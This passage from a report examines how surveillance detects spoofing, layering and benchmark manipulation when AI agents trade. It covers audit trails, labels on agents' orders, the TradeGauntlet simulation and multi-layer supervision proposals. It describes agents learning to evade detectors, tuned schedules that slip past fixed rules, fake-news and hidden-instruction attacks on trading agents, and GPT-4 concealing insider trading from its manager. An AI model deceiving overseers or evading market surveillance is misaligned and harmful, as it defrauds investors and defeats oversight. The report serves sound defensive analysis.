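The same rule would flag some honest market makers. Suppose a firm is bidding for 5,000 shares and offering 5,000, and somebody buys 500 from it. The price starts to rise, so the firm cancels its bid and posts a higher one. R is 10, although the firm was willing to buy at its original price. A better rule would require the pattern to recur many times, or compare how often the account's large and small orders execute, as investigators did with Coscia.

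**Layering.** If the agent splits its bid into four orders of 5,000 shares at different prices, a rule that examines each order separately computes an R of 5 every time and raises no alert. A layering rule adds up the canceled orders on one side, which brings R back to 20. It may also require those orders to cover at least three price levels before raising an alert.

Surveillance software looks for self-matches, which are trades with the same trader on both sides. They are easy to find when the trader uses one account. If the trader uses two, as Eisenberg did on Mango Markets, the software also needs records of who owns each account.

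The EU's RTS 9, a technical standard under MiFID II, requires exchanges to calculate an order-to-trade ratio for each member firm and each instrument at least once per trading session. The ratio is the number of orders divided by the number of trades, minus one, and changes and cancellations count as orders. The spoof above counts as three orders and one trade, so its ratio is only 2. RTS 9 also requires a ratio based on quantity, which would be at least 20 for the spoof.

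Each exchange sets its own maximum ratio. RTS 9 is poorly suited to catching a retail customer's agent, because the exchange calculates the ratio for the whole member firm, so the firm's other orders mask one customer's cancellations. It is more useful for limiting traffic that could overload an exchange's systems.

A typical rule for detecting manipulation of closing prices combines an account's share of late trading with the price change. It might flag an account responsible for 30 percent of the volume in the last five minutes if the price moved at least 1 percent in the direction of its trades. Index funds sometimes trigger this alert too. Unlike them, a benchmark manipulator holds a contract that gains from the resulting closing price, and he may hold it at another firm or on another exchange. Haque (2026) reports in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that AI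 could help track abuse across instruments and venues. It would still need access to the data from each of them.

### Records that connect orders to accounts

In May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed months to work out what had happened. Two years later the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders in US shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report each step of an order by the following morning. Each customer has the same code at every broker, so a regulator can link a false bid at one broker to a sale at another.

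The CAT doesn't include futures or crypto. If a trader spoofed a stock-index future to get a better price on an index fund, the database would contain the fund trade but not the futures orders.

Privacy and cost have made the CAT controversial. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, so a regulator who finds a suspicious customer code has to ask the broker who the customer is. The code is the most valuable part of the CAT for detecting spoofing, and investigators don't need names until they have found something. In July a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's plan for funding the system, and later that year the agency began a broad review of the CAT.

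The EU has no comparable database of all orders. Investment firms report completed trades to their national regulator by the end of the next working day, but those reports don't include canceled orders. To find a spoof, the regulator has to get the order records from the exchange, which must keep them for at least five years.

Regulators in the EU depend heavily on suspicious transaction and order reports. Exchanges, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, must file one without delay when they reasonably suspect market abuse, even if the order was never executed. EU rules require some human analysis as well as software. A firm that examines a suspicious order and decides not to report it must keep a record of its reasons for five years. That record could later show that a firm noticed an agent's cancellations and why it chose not to report them.

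American brokers file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's financial-crime unit, generally within 30 days. In both systems the firm must not tell the customer about the report. So if a customer's agent has learned to spoof, the broker may notice first and not tell him, although it can still restrict his account.

### Labels on algorithmic orders

No rule in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to require an order to show that an AI agent placed it. EU law comes closest, because it requires exchanges to make their members flag orders generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm, so an investigator can collect all of one program's orders. But the flag is the same for a three-line rule and a language model, and the algorithm's identifier doesn't show whether the vendor has recently updated the model.

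The EU's flag was designed for algorithms that investment firms run. If a customer's own agent sends orders through an online broker, the exchange's records may attribute them to the customer. The American company CME requires each order on its futures exchanges to show whether a person or an automated system entered it, but this label also doesn't distinguish AI from other software.

India's securities regulator has gone further for retail customers. Rules it adopted in 2025 and phased in by April 2026 require orders from retail algorithms to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. The rules cover algorithms in general, but they show that an identifier can follow an order from a small customer's program to the exchange.

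### AI tools in use and under construction

Nasdaq began using machine learning to monitor its US stock market in 2019, and FINRA later adopted deep learning to look for manipulation. Such systems typically learn from cases that analysts have reviewed and rank new activity by how closely it resembles those cases. They can combine many weak clues that a fixed threshold would miss, and analysts still review the results.

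The CFTC, which started from much further behind, announced in August 2025 that it was adopting Nasdaq's surveillance platform. Markets Media's *CFTC Enhances Surveillance with Nasdaq Technology* (2025) says the platform replaces a system from the 1990s. Caroline Pham, then the acting chair, said it would give the agency automated alerts and cross-market analytics "for the first time", according to The TRADE's *CFTC and Nasdaq partner to provide advanced surveillance capabilities*. Futures exchanges have long had automated alerts of their own, so the markets were already being watched, but the CFTC depended on the exchanges more than one might expect.

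It is less clear how much AI the CFTC now uses. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was using new tools, "from AI to automation and other surveillance systems that we're building out", according to FedScoop. PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026) adds that he mentioned agent-based tools for market surveillance. In October he said the agency was still building its AI, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Most likely, some tools are in use and the more ambitious ones are not finished.

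At the April hearing, a member of Congress pointed out that the CFTC's staff had fallen 20 percent since late 2024. Selig replied that the agency was working more efficiently than ever. Automated alerts save time in finding suspicious orders, but someone has to review each alert, so a better detector could leave a smaller staff with more to review.

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, December 4, 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications. Monitoring exposures, the amounts firms stand to gain or lose if prices move, might reveal the outside contract behind a benchmark scheme. Monitoring communications could find emails like Athena's, but it would be much less useful against an agent that learned on its own to manipulate.

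Britain's FCA is at an earlier stage, still considering the use of AI agents. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in a draft speech in October that they could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, leaving difficult judgments to people, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). At a conference in Paris, ESMA's executive director, Natasha Cazenave, described both ambitions and obstacles for AI in supervision, according to Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*.

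### Identifying agents

A regulator could require each order placed by an agent to carry a label identifying it as an agent's order, with the developer and model version. If a thinly traded share crashed after a false headline, investigators could quickly check whether the sales came from agents running on the same model. Today they would have to ask each broker, and some brokers wouldn't know. Robinhood could easily supply a basic label, since it already puts outside agents in dedicated accounts.

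Rulemaking has barely begun. In May, Selig said the CFTC might regulate how exchanges and other regulated firms use AI (Corso, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026). The agency's October forum asked whether and how the CFTC's existing rules should apply when agents trade (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). In other fields, the problem of controlling agents has led to many efforts to give them verifiable identities (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

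One objection to labeling orders placed by agents is that nobody has a good definition of such an order. A customer might ask a chatbot for advice and type the order himself, approve the chatbot's order with one tap, or let it trade all night without his approval. Many professional programs also combine an AI forecast with a fixed trading rule. A broad definition would cover nearly every order on the exchange, and a narrow one would encourage people to add a meaningless approval step to avoid the label.

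A deliberate manipulator also has good reason to leave the label off, and regulators could punish him only if they caught him. If other traders could see the labels, they could single out agents to exploit, much as Larsen and Veiby exploited Timber Hill's pricing program, so only exchanges and regulators should receive them. Labels would still be more useful for studying crashes and deceived agents than for catching deliberate manipulators.

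Some in the industry doubt that new AI rules are needed. John Lothian News reports that members of a CFTC advisory committee warned against overregulating AI. Don Wilson, whose firm DRW won the manipulation case described earlier, wanted AI companies to release their newest models as soon as possible, arguing that this would reduce market risks, including hacking. Better models may well resist false news and planted instructions, but a model that is better at making money might also be better at finding profitable ways to manipulate markets.

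The AFM thinks supervisors should define clear accountability standards before trading agents are deployed at scale. It would treat well-governed systems more predictably and examine opaque ones more closely.

### Supervising agents with other agents

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose replacing occasional reviews with continuous supervision by software, some of it consisting of AI agents. Byrd is the researcher whose RL agent learned to spoof. The proposal has four layers:

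1. A module beside each trading model enforces limits on its behavior within milliseconds.
2. The firm's own modules collect data from all its models and enforce its policies and local law.
3. Agents run by regulators examine anonymized data from many firms for collusion and other patterns that no single firm could see.
4. Independent auditors run their own checks.

The first module might block a learned spoofer's next large bid after a few suspicious cancellations, while a conventional alert would reach an analyst hours later. The third layer could search for the learned collusion described earlier, which may look normal inside each firm. The paper includes a case study of spoofing that emerges among several trading agents, but the whole system is a design that no regulator is reported to have built.

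Kurshan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could take over a supervising agent, just like a trading agent, through a hidden instruction or a back door. In response, they propose dividing the work among independent modules of different kinds and keeping human control over how much the modules may do. But their proposal also relies on standardized libraries of modules, and a flaw in a popular standard module would affect many firms at once.

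The modules could also teach agents to evade detection. Kurshan and colleagues suggest using the modules to train trading models through reinforcement learning, but Byrd's experiment with reward shaping illustrated that such training discourages only the behavior the detector recognizes. The AFM describes a deliberately pessimistic scenario in which self-learning systems infer which behavior triggers alerts and which trades are easiest to justify. Keeping some detectors out of training would help, since agents couldn't practice evading them.

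Anonymized data would also make it harder to tell that orders at two firms came from the same customer. A persistent code like the CAT's would solve this but would reduce privacy somewhat. Firms might object to paying for several layers of software whose false alarms could block honest orders in a falling market, when other traders most need those orders. A firm accused of manipulation would surely argue that the regulator's software had let the orders through.

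### Market-wide halts

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need a safeguard that could restrict or pause all trading if malfunctioning AI models caused a crash. Seers (2026) notes that the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. As recently as April, it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach by citing its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

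Breeden listed halts as one of several ideas that simulations could explore, not as a proposed rule. Another was building public policy goals into agents' objectives. She also doubted that people could realistically supervise everything an agent does.

US stock markets already pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous close, and again at 13 percent, except late in the day. At 20 percent the market closes until the next day. Individual shares have a separate five-minute pause. A halt aimed at agents would be worth adding only if it started sooner or stopped fewer traders. Wang and Saxena's simulation offers some support for such a halt. The existing pause they modeled never started after the false headline, but freezing the agents' orders after a sharp drop prevented most of the fall.

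An exchange would need the labels discussed above to know which orders come from agents and stop only those. Doing so would also stop agents that were buying, including any acting as market makers, and could make the fall worse. Stopping everyone avoids both problems but also blocks people who want to sell for reasons unrelated to AI.

Fear of a halt can also make traders sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the stock market early on two days. An attacker could also provoke a halt and profit from contracts that keep trading elsewhere. A halt can at best limit a crash. A spoof that moves one stock's price by two cents would never trigger a halt, however many times an agent repeated it.

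## Whether surveillance detects manipulation by agents

Researchers need records of known manipulation to measure how well surveillance works, but they have few. Court cases and regulators' orders supply some examples, but only of detected schemes. Many researchers therefore test detectors on artificial examples, often of the same kind they used to train them.

### What prosecuted cases leave out

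Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, used prosecuted cases from four US and Canadian stock exchanges to estimate how often traders manipulate closing prices. They estimated that manipulation had affected about 1 percent of all closing prices, and that for every instance that led to a prosecution, between 308 and 326 did not.

The prosecuted cases are also unrepresentative. In the paper's example, 50 people have a high IQ and 50 have a low IQ, and each group contains 10 manipulators. Regulators catch nine from the low-IQ group and one from the high-IQ group. In court records, people with a low IQ then appear nine times as likely to manipulate, although the true rates are equal. A detector trained on those records would mostly learn to recognize clumsy manipulation.

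Prosecution records omit manipulation that went undetected, so Comerton-Forde and Putniņš correct for this by estimating manipulation and detection together. The method works only if some known factor affects one and not the other, which is hard to verify. Their ratio of unprosecuted to prosecuted manipulation also includes cases that regulators noticed but did not prosecute, and the study predates today's agents. It is good evidence that most manipulation of closing prices went unpunished, but it can't be used to estimate how often surveillance detects manipulation by trading agents.

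Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, tried to count spoofing directly. They built six filters from court cases and applied them to Canadian order records from 2010 and 2011 that identified each trader by a code. In an average stock, the filters found 128 attempted spoofing orders a day and five successful ones, where success meant that the trader's order on the other side executed.

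Nobody confirmed that any of these orders was a spoof. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that spoofing is hard to distinguish from market making, and they chose strict filters that probably miss some spoofing. After the SEC announced manipulation cases, the number of these orders fell in stocks that also traded in the United States, but not in those listed only in Canada. This supports their interpretation but does not prove it, because both spoofers and honest traders who worried about looking suspicious would have had reason to stop.

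Other researchers have used a rule to label examples as manipulation. In *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model*, Tuccella, Nadler and Şerban (2021) labeled cryptocurrency orders as spoofs if they passed three thresholds, then trained a neural network to predict those labels two seconds in advance. The network's accuracy therefore measures only how well it reproduced the rule's labels. When trained on one sample, it averaged about 74 percent accuracy on that sample and about 65 percent on the others, where guessing would score 50 percent. After the researchers trained it on all four samples together, it still raised false alarms on 68 percent of the normal periods in one of them.

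### A detector tested against a regulator's list

The best recent test uses real accusations of manipulation. In July 2025 SEBI, India's securities regulator, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of bank shares to profit on options. Jane Street denies it. SEBI's order lists 18 days of alleged manipulation.

In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) trained detectors on option prices from 2022, which had no days on SEBI's list. They set the alert thresholds using 2023 and tested the detectors on 2024, which had 209 trading days, ten of them on the list. The best detector flagged all ten but also 31 other days, so only 24 percent of its alerts matched the list. For the other six models, the share was between 19 and 27 percent. A version of the best detector that raised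 26 alerts instead of 41 missed three of the listed days.

Some of the 31 extra alerts may be correct. SEBI selected the 30 most profitable days for detailed review, so it could have left out a less profitable day with the same pattern. Chen and Hybinette found that a similar mix of inputs drove the alerts on listed and unlisted days. They concede that any extreme day might look similar, since the detector has only three inputs. The two highest-scoring unlisted days coincided with the results of India's 2024 general election, an obvious cause of price jumps.

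The perfect score on listed days is also limited evidence that the surveillance works, because the days used to set the thresholds and the days used to test them came from one alleged scheme by one firm. A tribunal may still decide that the scheme was not manipulation.

A related detector did worse at separating suspicious days from others in thinly traded US shares. The SEC had accused a trader of more than a thousand rapid pump-and-dump episodes. The detector flagged 30 of the 31 test days with alleged episodes, but also 28 of 49 comparison days.

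### Language models as traders

None of these studies tests an AI agent, but *TradeGauntlet*, from November 2026, tests two of Anthropic's language models in a simulated market. It reports 1,680 sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, each lasting 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders and its recent trades, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (trading units) cheaply or to act as a market maker. In half the sessions, the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

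In some sessions, the only pre-trade check was a limit on the agent's total position. In others, a check rejected orders that were too large, that would spread the agent's quotes over more than two prices on one side, or that would trade against the agent's own orders. The strictest setting also capped the total quantity the agent could display on each side. Surveillance software then searched the completed sessions for spoofing, layering and self-matches.

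Every alert was a self-match, and neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. The table shows the market-making results. In it, "fills" means the smaller of the quantities bought and sold.

| Model and prompt | Pre-trade checks | Sessions with an alert | Average fills, in lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Strictest | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
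| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Strictest | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Strictest | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Strictest | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Sonnet's self-matches happened when it sent an order that crossed one of its own waiting quotes, even though its input listed those quotes. These self-matches look like mistakes rather than wash trades. A broker would still want to prevent them, because its analysts would have to review each resulting alert.

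The strictest checks eliminated the alerts but reduced Sonnet's fills by about 15 percent. Of the 89 orders they rejected, 63 would have spread Sonnet's quotes over too many prices, which market makers often do for good reasons. Only 16 would have been self-matches, and nine exceeded the cap on displayed quantity. A check that blocked only self-matches would probably have removed the same alerts with a much smaller reduction in fills.

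The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without a detectable loss of fills. For Haiku, which rarely traded with itself, the reminder reduced fills by about a fifth and had no detectable benefit. The experiment covered only one wording, and 7 to 8 percent of sessions were excluded because the model gave an unreadable reply. A firm can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another.

Neither model triggered a spoofing or layering alert in the 600 sessions without these checks, which is encouraging. But both had legitimate tasks and made only about a dozen decisions per session, and neither was trained on the profit. Byrd's RL agent, by contrast, learned to spoof over ten simulated days. The 600 sessions could also have missed rare spoofing. If the models spoofed in one session out of 200, and the sessions were independent, 600 sessions would contain no example about 5 percent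 of the time. One in 200 of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts would be 750 accounts.

### How a check can guarantee zero alerts

The zeros in the table result from the design of the checks, which stop any order that would trade against the agent's own quote before it reaches the market. No self-match can occur, so the software that looks for self-matches finds none.

The cap on displayed quantity also keeps one of the spoofing alerts from going off. Suppose other traders usually display 10 lots at the best price. The cap rejects any order that would bring the agent's total on one side above twice that amount, or 20 lots. The alert requires false orders that add up to at least three times what others display, or 30 lots. Once the market has accepted an order, its quantity can only shrink, as others trade with it or the agent cancels it, so the total never reaches 30. The researchers prove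 that the alert can't go off whenever the cap's multiple is lower than the alert's, even if the quantity other traders display keeps changing.

A firm that reports no surveillance alerts since it installed checks on its agent's orders has shown only that the checks work. The agent may still be trying to place the same orders as before, with the checks blocking them before they can trigger an alert.

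Rejected orders are better evidence about the agent than alerts. Sonnet attempted 16 self-matches in the sessions with no alerts. A firm can also run the agent in a simulator with the checks turned off. To test the surveillance software, the firm has to feed it trading that the checks haven't filtered.

### Detection and false alarms

*TradeGauntlet* also compares three detectors on scripted traders: the fixed rules used above, a variant of the order-to-trade ratio described in the previous section, and a learned detector that uses a simple statistical model to combine seven measurements of a session into a score. A search program tuned trading schedules against the fixed rules, and these schedules went undetected in all 2,400 simulated test sessions. Many of them did raise alerts when replayed on real price movements without pre-trade checks.

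| Detector | False alerts on a large market maker | False alerts on other honest traders | Tuned schedules detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 2,400 |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 | 1,816 of 2,400 |
| Learned detector | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |

The learned detector flagged every manipulative session, but this perfect recall is easy to overrate. The researchers trained it on 600 sessions from the same family of schedules. It relied most on a feature that every schedule in the family had and the honest scripts lacked, and a real manipulator's trading might lack it too. Byrd's recognizer, described earlier, was nearly perfect for a similar reason, because all its examples of spoofing came from one program.

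The detector also falsely flagged 15 of the 500 honest sessions, or 3 percent, and all 15 belonged to the large market maker, which replaces its quotes often. An exchange using this detector would repeatedly investigate one of the firms that other traders most depend on, and the exchange's analysts might start to dismiss alerts about it.

Requiring the two detectors to agree would have removed only one of the learned detector's 15 false alerts and lost about a quarter of the true detections. At least one detector flagged the large market maker in 23 sessions, which means that the other 14 false alerts were also false alerts under the order-to-trade ratio. The two detectors make the same mistakes because both respond to frequent cancellations.

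Profit from moving the price doesn't separate honest traders from manipulators either. In one setting, a patient but honest market maker gained more from price reactions to displayed orders than any tuned schedule did. A firm that tests its agent by removing those reactions and measuring the lost profit would have to compare that loss with what an honest strategy loses in the same test.

Language models are not obviously better detectors. In Ren and colleagues' ReguSim experiment, language-model monitors relied partly on names that revealed each trader's role. When the researchers removed the names, the monitors' scores, which combine recall with the share of alerts that were correct, fell by 8 to 18 points. A simple supervised detector did better than the monitors.

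### When manipulation is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose an exchange monitors 100,000 trading sessions, 100 of which are manipulative. Its detector flags 90 percent of the manipulative sessions and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would then flag 90 manipulative sessions and 4,995 honest ones, so about 98 percent of its alerts would be false.

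| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alerts | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts, or 1.8 percent, are correct. If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. For at least half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.09 percent of honest sessions, or 90 sessions.

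The share of correct alerts, called precision, is

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

p is the share of sessions that are manipulative, r is recall, and f is the share of honest sessions that the detector wrongly flags. If 1 percent of sessions were manipulative, the share that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated for closing prices, the same detector's precision would rise to about 15 percent. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figures without knowing how common manipulation is in the market, and nobody knows how common manipulation by agents is.

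The detector tested on SEBI's list had a precision as high as 24 percent partly because almost one day in 20 was on the list. If manipulation affected only one day in a thousand and the detector made errors at the same rate, its precision would be below 1 percent.

*Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports that false alerts often make up more than 95 percent of all alerts in checks for money laundering. The paper notes that trade surveillance also relies mainly on fixed rules and simple thresholds, but it doesn't give a false-alert rate for trade surveillance.

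Surveillance teams can rank alerts and review as many as they have time for, starting with those from accounts that repeat the same pattern. Ranking helps most against a program that runs the same spoof thousands of times and least against an agent that manipulates one closing price a month.

### Schemes that order alerts are likely to miss

Most order alerts flag suspicious trades and cancellations by one account in one market. Some manipulation doesn't fit this pattern, so detecting it requires other data.

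**Trades combined with social media posts.** Byrd's posting agent, described earlier, bought and sold shares while a language model wrote messages about them. Its trades could all be genuine and its posts all opinions, so an investigator would need to connect the two using the time and text of each post, the identity behind the social media account, and the same person's trading records. A broker that hosts the agent may have most of this in its logs. Otherwise, the social media company holds the post and account records, and the broker holds the trading records. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) proposes combining market data with measures of public attention. That could show that a share's price and discussion of it rose together, but honest enthusiasm has the same effect.

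The Jane Street case shows how much detection depends on combining records from different markets. SEBI alleges that the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, raising the bank index, while using options to bet that it would fall. The purchases would look like ordinary buying to anyone who couldn't see the options trades.

Some of the alleged trading barely moved the index, which was nearly flat in the final hour of trading on July 10, 2024. According to Chen and Hybinette, only data that identified the traders revealed the alleged selling, which made up more than 35 percent of trading in the relevant futures. Public prices don't show whether selling prevented a rise. Detecting this requires data that link each owner's positions and trades across shares, futures and options. The main US audit trail can't supply all of these data because it leaves out futures.

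Even linked data may not settle a case. In September 2026, Jane Street told an Indian tribunal that two earlier surveillance reports, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by a SEBI department, had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, while the period covered by SEBI's later order extended to March 2025. If SEBI is right, the earlier reviews missed a large scheme, but if Jane Street is right, the later review mistook lawful trading for manipulation.

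The case was ongoing in October, when Jane Street again denied manipulation (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). SEBI replied that the firm had enough documents and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

SEBI has since accused two related entities of a similar scheme. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that they allegedly distorted prices with futures trades to profit on options in smaller, less liquid stocks.

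If an attacker plants a false story and another person's agent buys shares because of it, the order records show only that a customer bought after news came out. The attacker's own sale may be a single ordinary order. An investigator would need records of what the agent read, with sources and times, and of which memories it used for each decision. They could then look for traders who bought before the false story appeared and sold to the agents that read it.

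Researchers have measured how often attacks on trading agents succeed, but not how well anyone can trace them. Ren and colleagues describe a test called AutoRedTrader, in which 69 percent of the fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7 percent changed the trade. In another experiment, on teams of trading agents, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so an owner who investigates only after losing money would miss many attacks. Ren and colleagues found no agent design that records which stored beliefs each decision relied on, so even an owner who discovered a false story might not find every trade it caused.

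The reinforcement learning agents in the collusion study by Dou and colleagues earned extra profit by placing smaller orders than competitors would. They placed no false orders and exchanged no messages, so surveillance that looks for either would have nothing to find. To detect this collusion, a regulator would need orders from all the firms involved, linked to the agents that placed them, and copies of the agents to test in a simulator.

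Reading an agent's reasoning would be a poor way to detect manipulation. In a pricing experiment that Ren and colleagues discuss, the model that colluded most stated its cooperative intent openly, but its reasoning did not accurately explain its decisions. The model whose reasoning was most accurate still charged more than the competitive price. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination among agents at different firms in a live market. They suggest looking first in public trading contests, where trades are recorded on a blockchain and anyone can check whether the agents' positions move together.

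### Why agents might be easier to supervise

Agents are also easier to investigate than human traders in some ways. A trader may never write down why he placed an order, but a language-model agent can record its inputs, its instructions and every order it attempts. Investigators can rerun it, and its owner can test it before it trades with real money.

The 1,680 test sessions in *TradeGauntlet* cost $18.60, or about one cent each. They revealed Sonnet's self-matches before any reached a broker, and they showed which checks caused most of the lost trades. A small firm could afford to repeat such a test after every change to the model or the prompt. Skipping it would be hard to justify, even though a simulator can't show how the agent will behave in every live market.

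An agent is less likely than ordinary software to repeat its decisions when rerun. Ren and colleagues report that the most capable models in one study repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50 and 96 percent of the time. If a second run gives a different answer, the cause may be chance, an updated model or a missing input. An investigator should therefore save the model version and run it many times. Enough runs can show how the agent tends to act, but they can't prove why it placed a particular order.

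An agent's log can also contain false reasons for its trades. In an older experiment described by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 received an insider tip while acting as a trader under pressure. In most runs it used the tip, and it usually concealed this in its report to the manager, though its orders would have exposed the trade.

Language models may also refuse to manipulate markets. *TradeGauntlet* asked Sonnet 5.5 to design trading schedules that would profit from false orders without triggering alerts. The model declined in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. Refusal is a real obstacle for a customer who simply asks an agent to spoof, and a program with fixed rules would not refuse.

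However, the request was unusually explicit, and the researchers tried only one model and one wording. The result doesn't show what Sonnet would do if its owner asked only for profit and false orders turned out to be profitable. A refusal by one model also can't protect the market from other programs. The researchers used an ordinary search program, which couldn't refuse, to find their undetected schedules.
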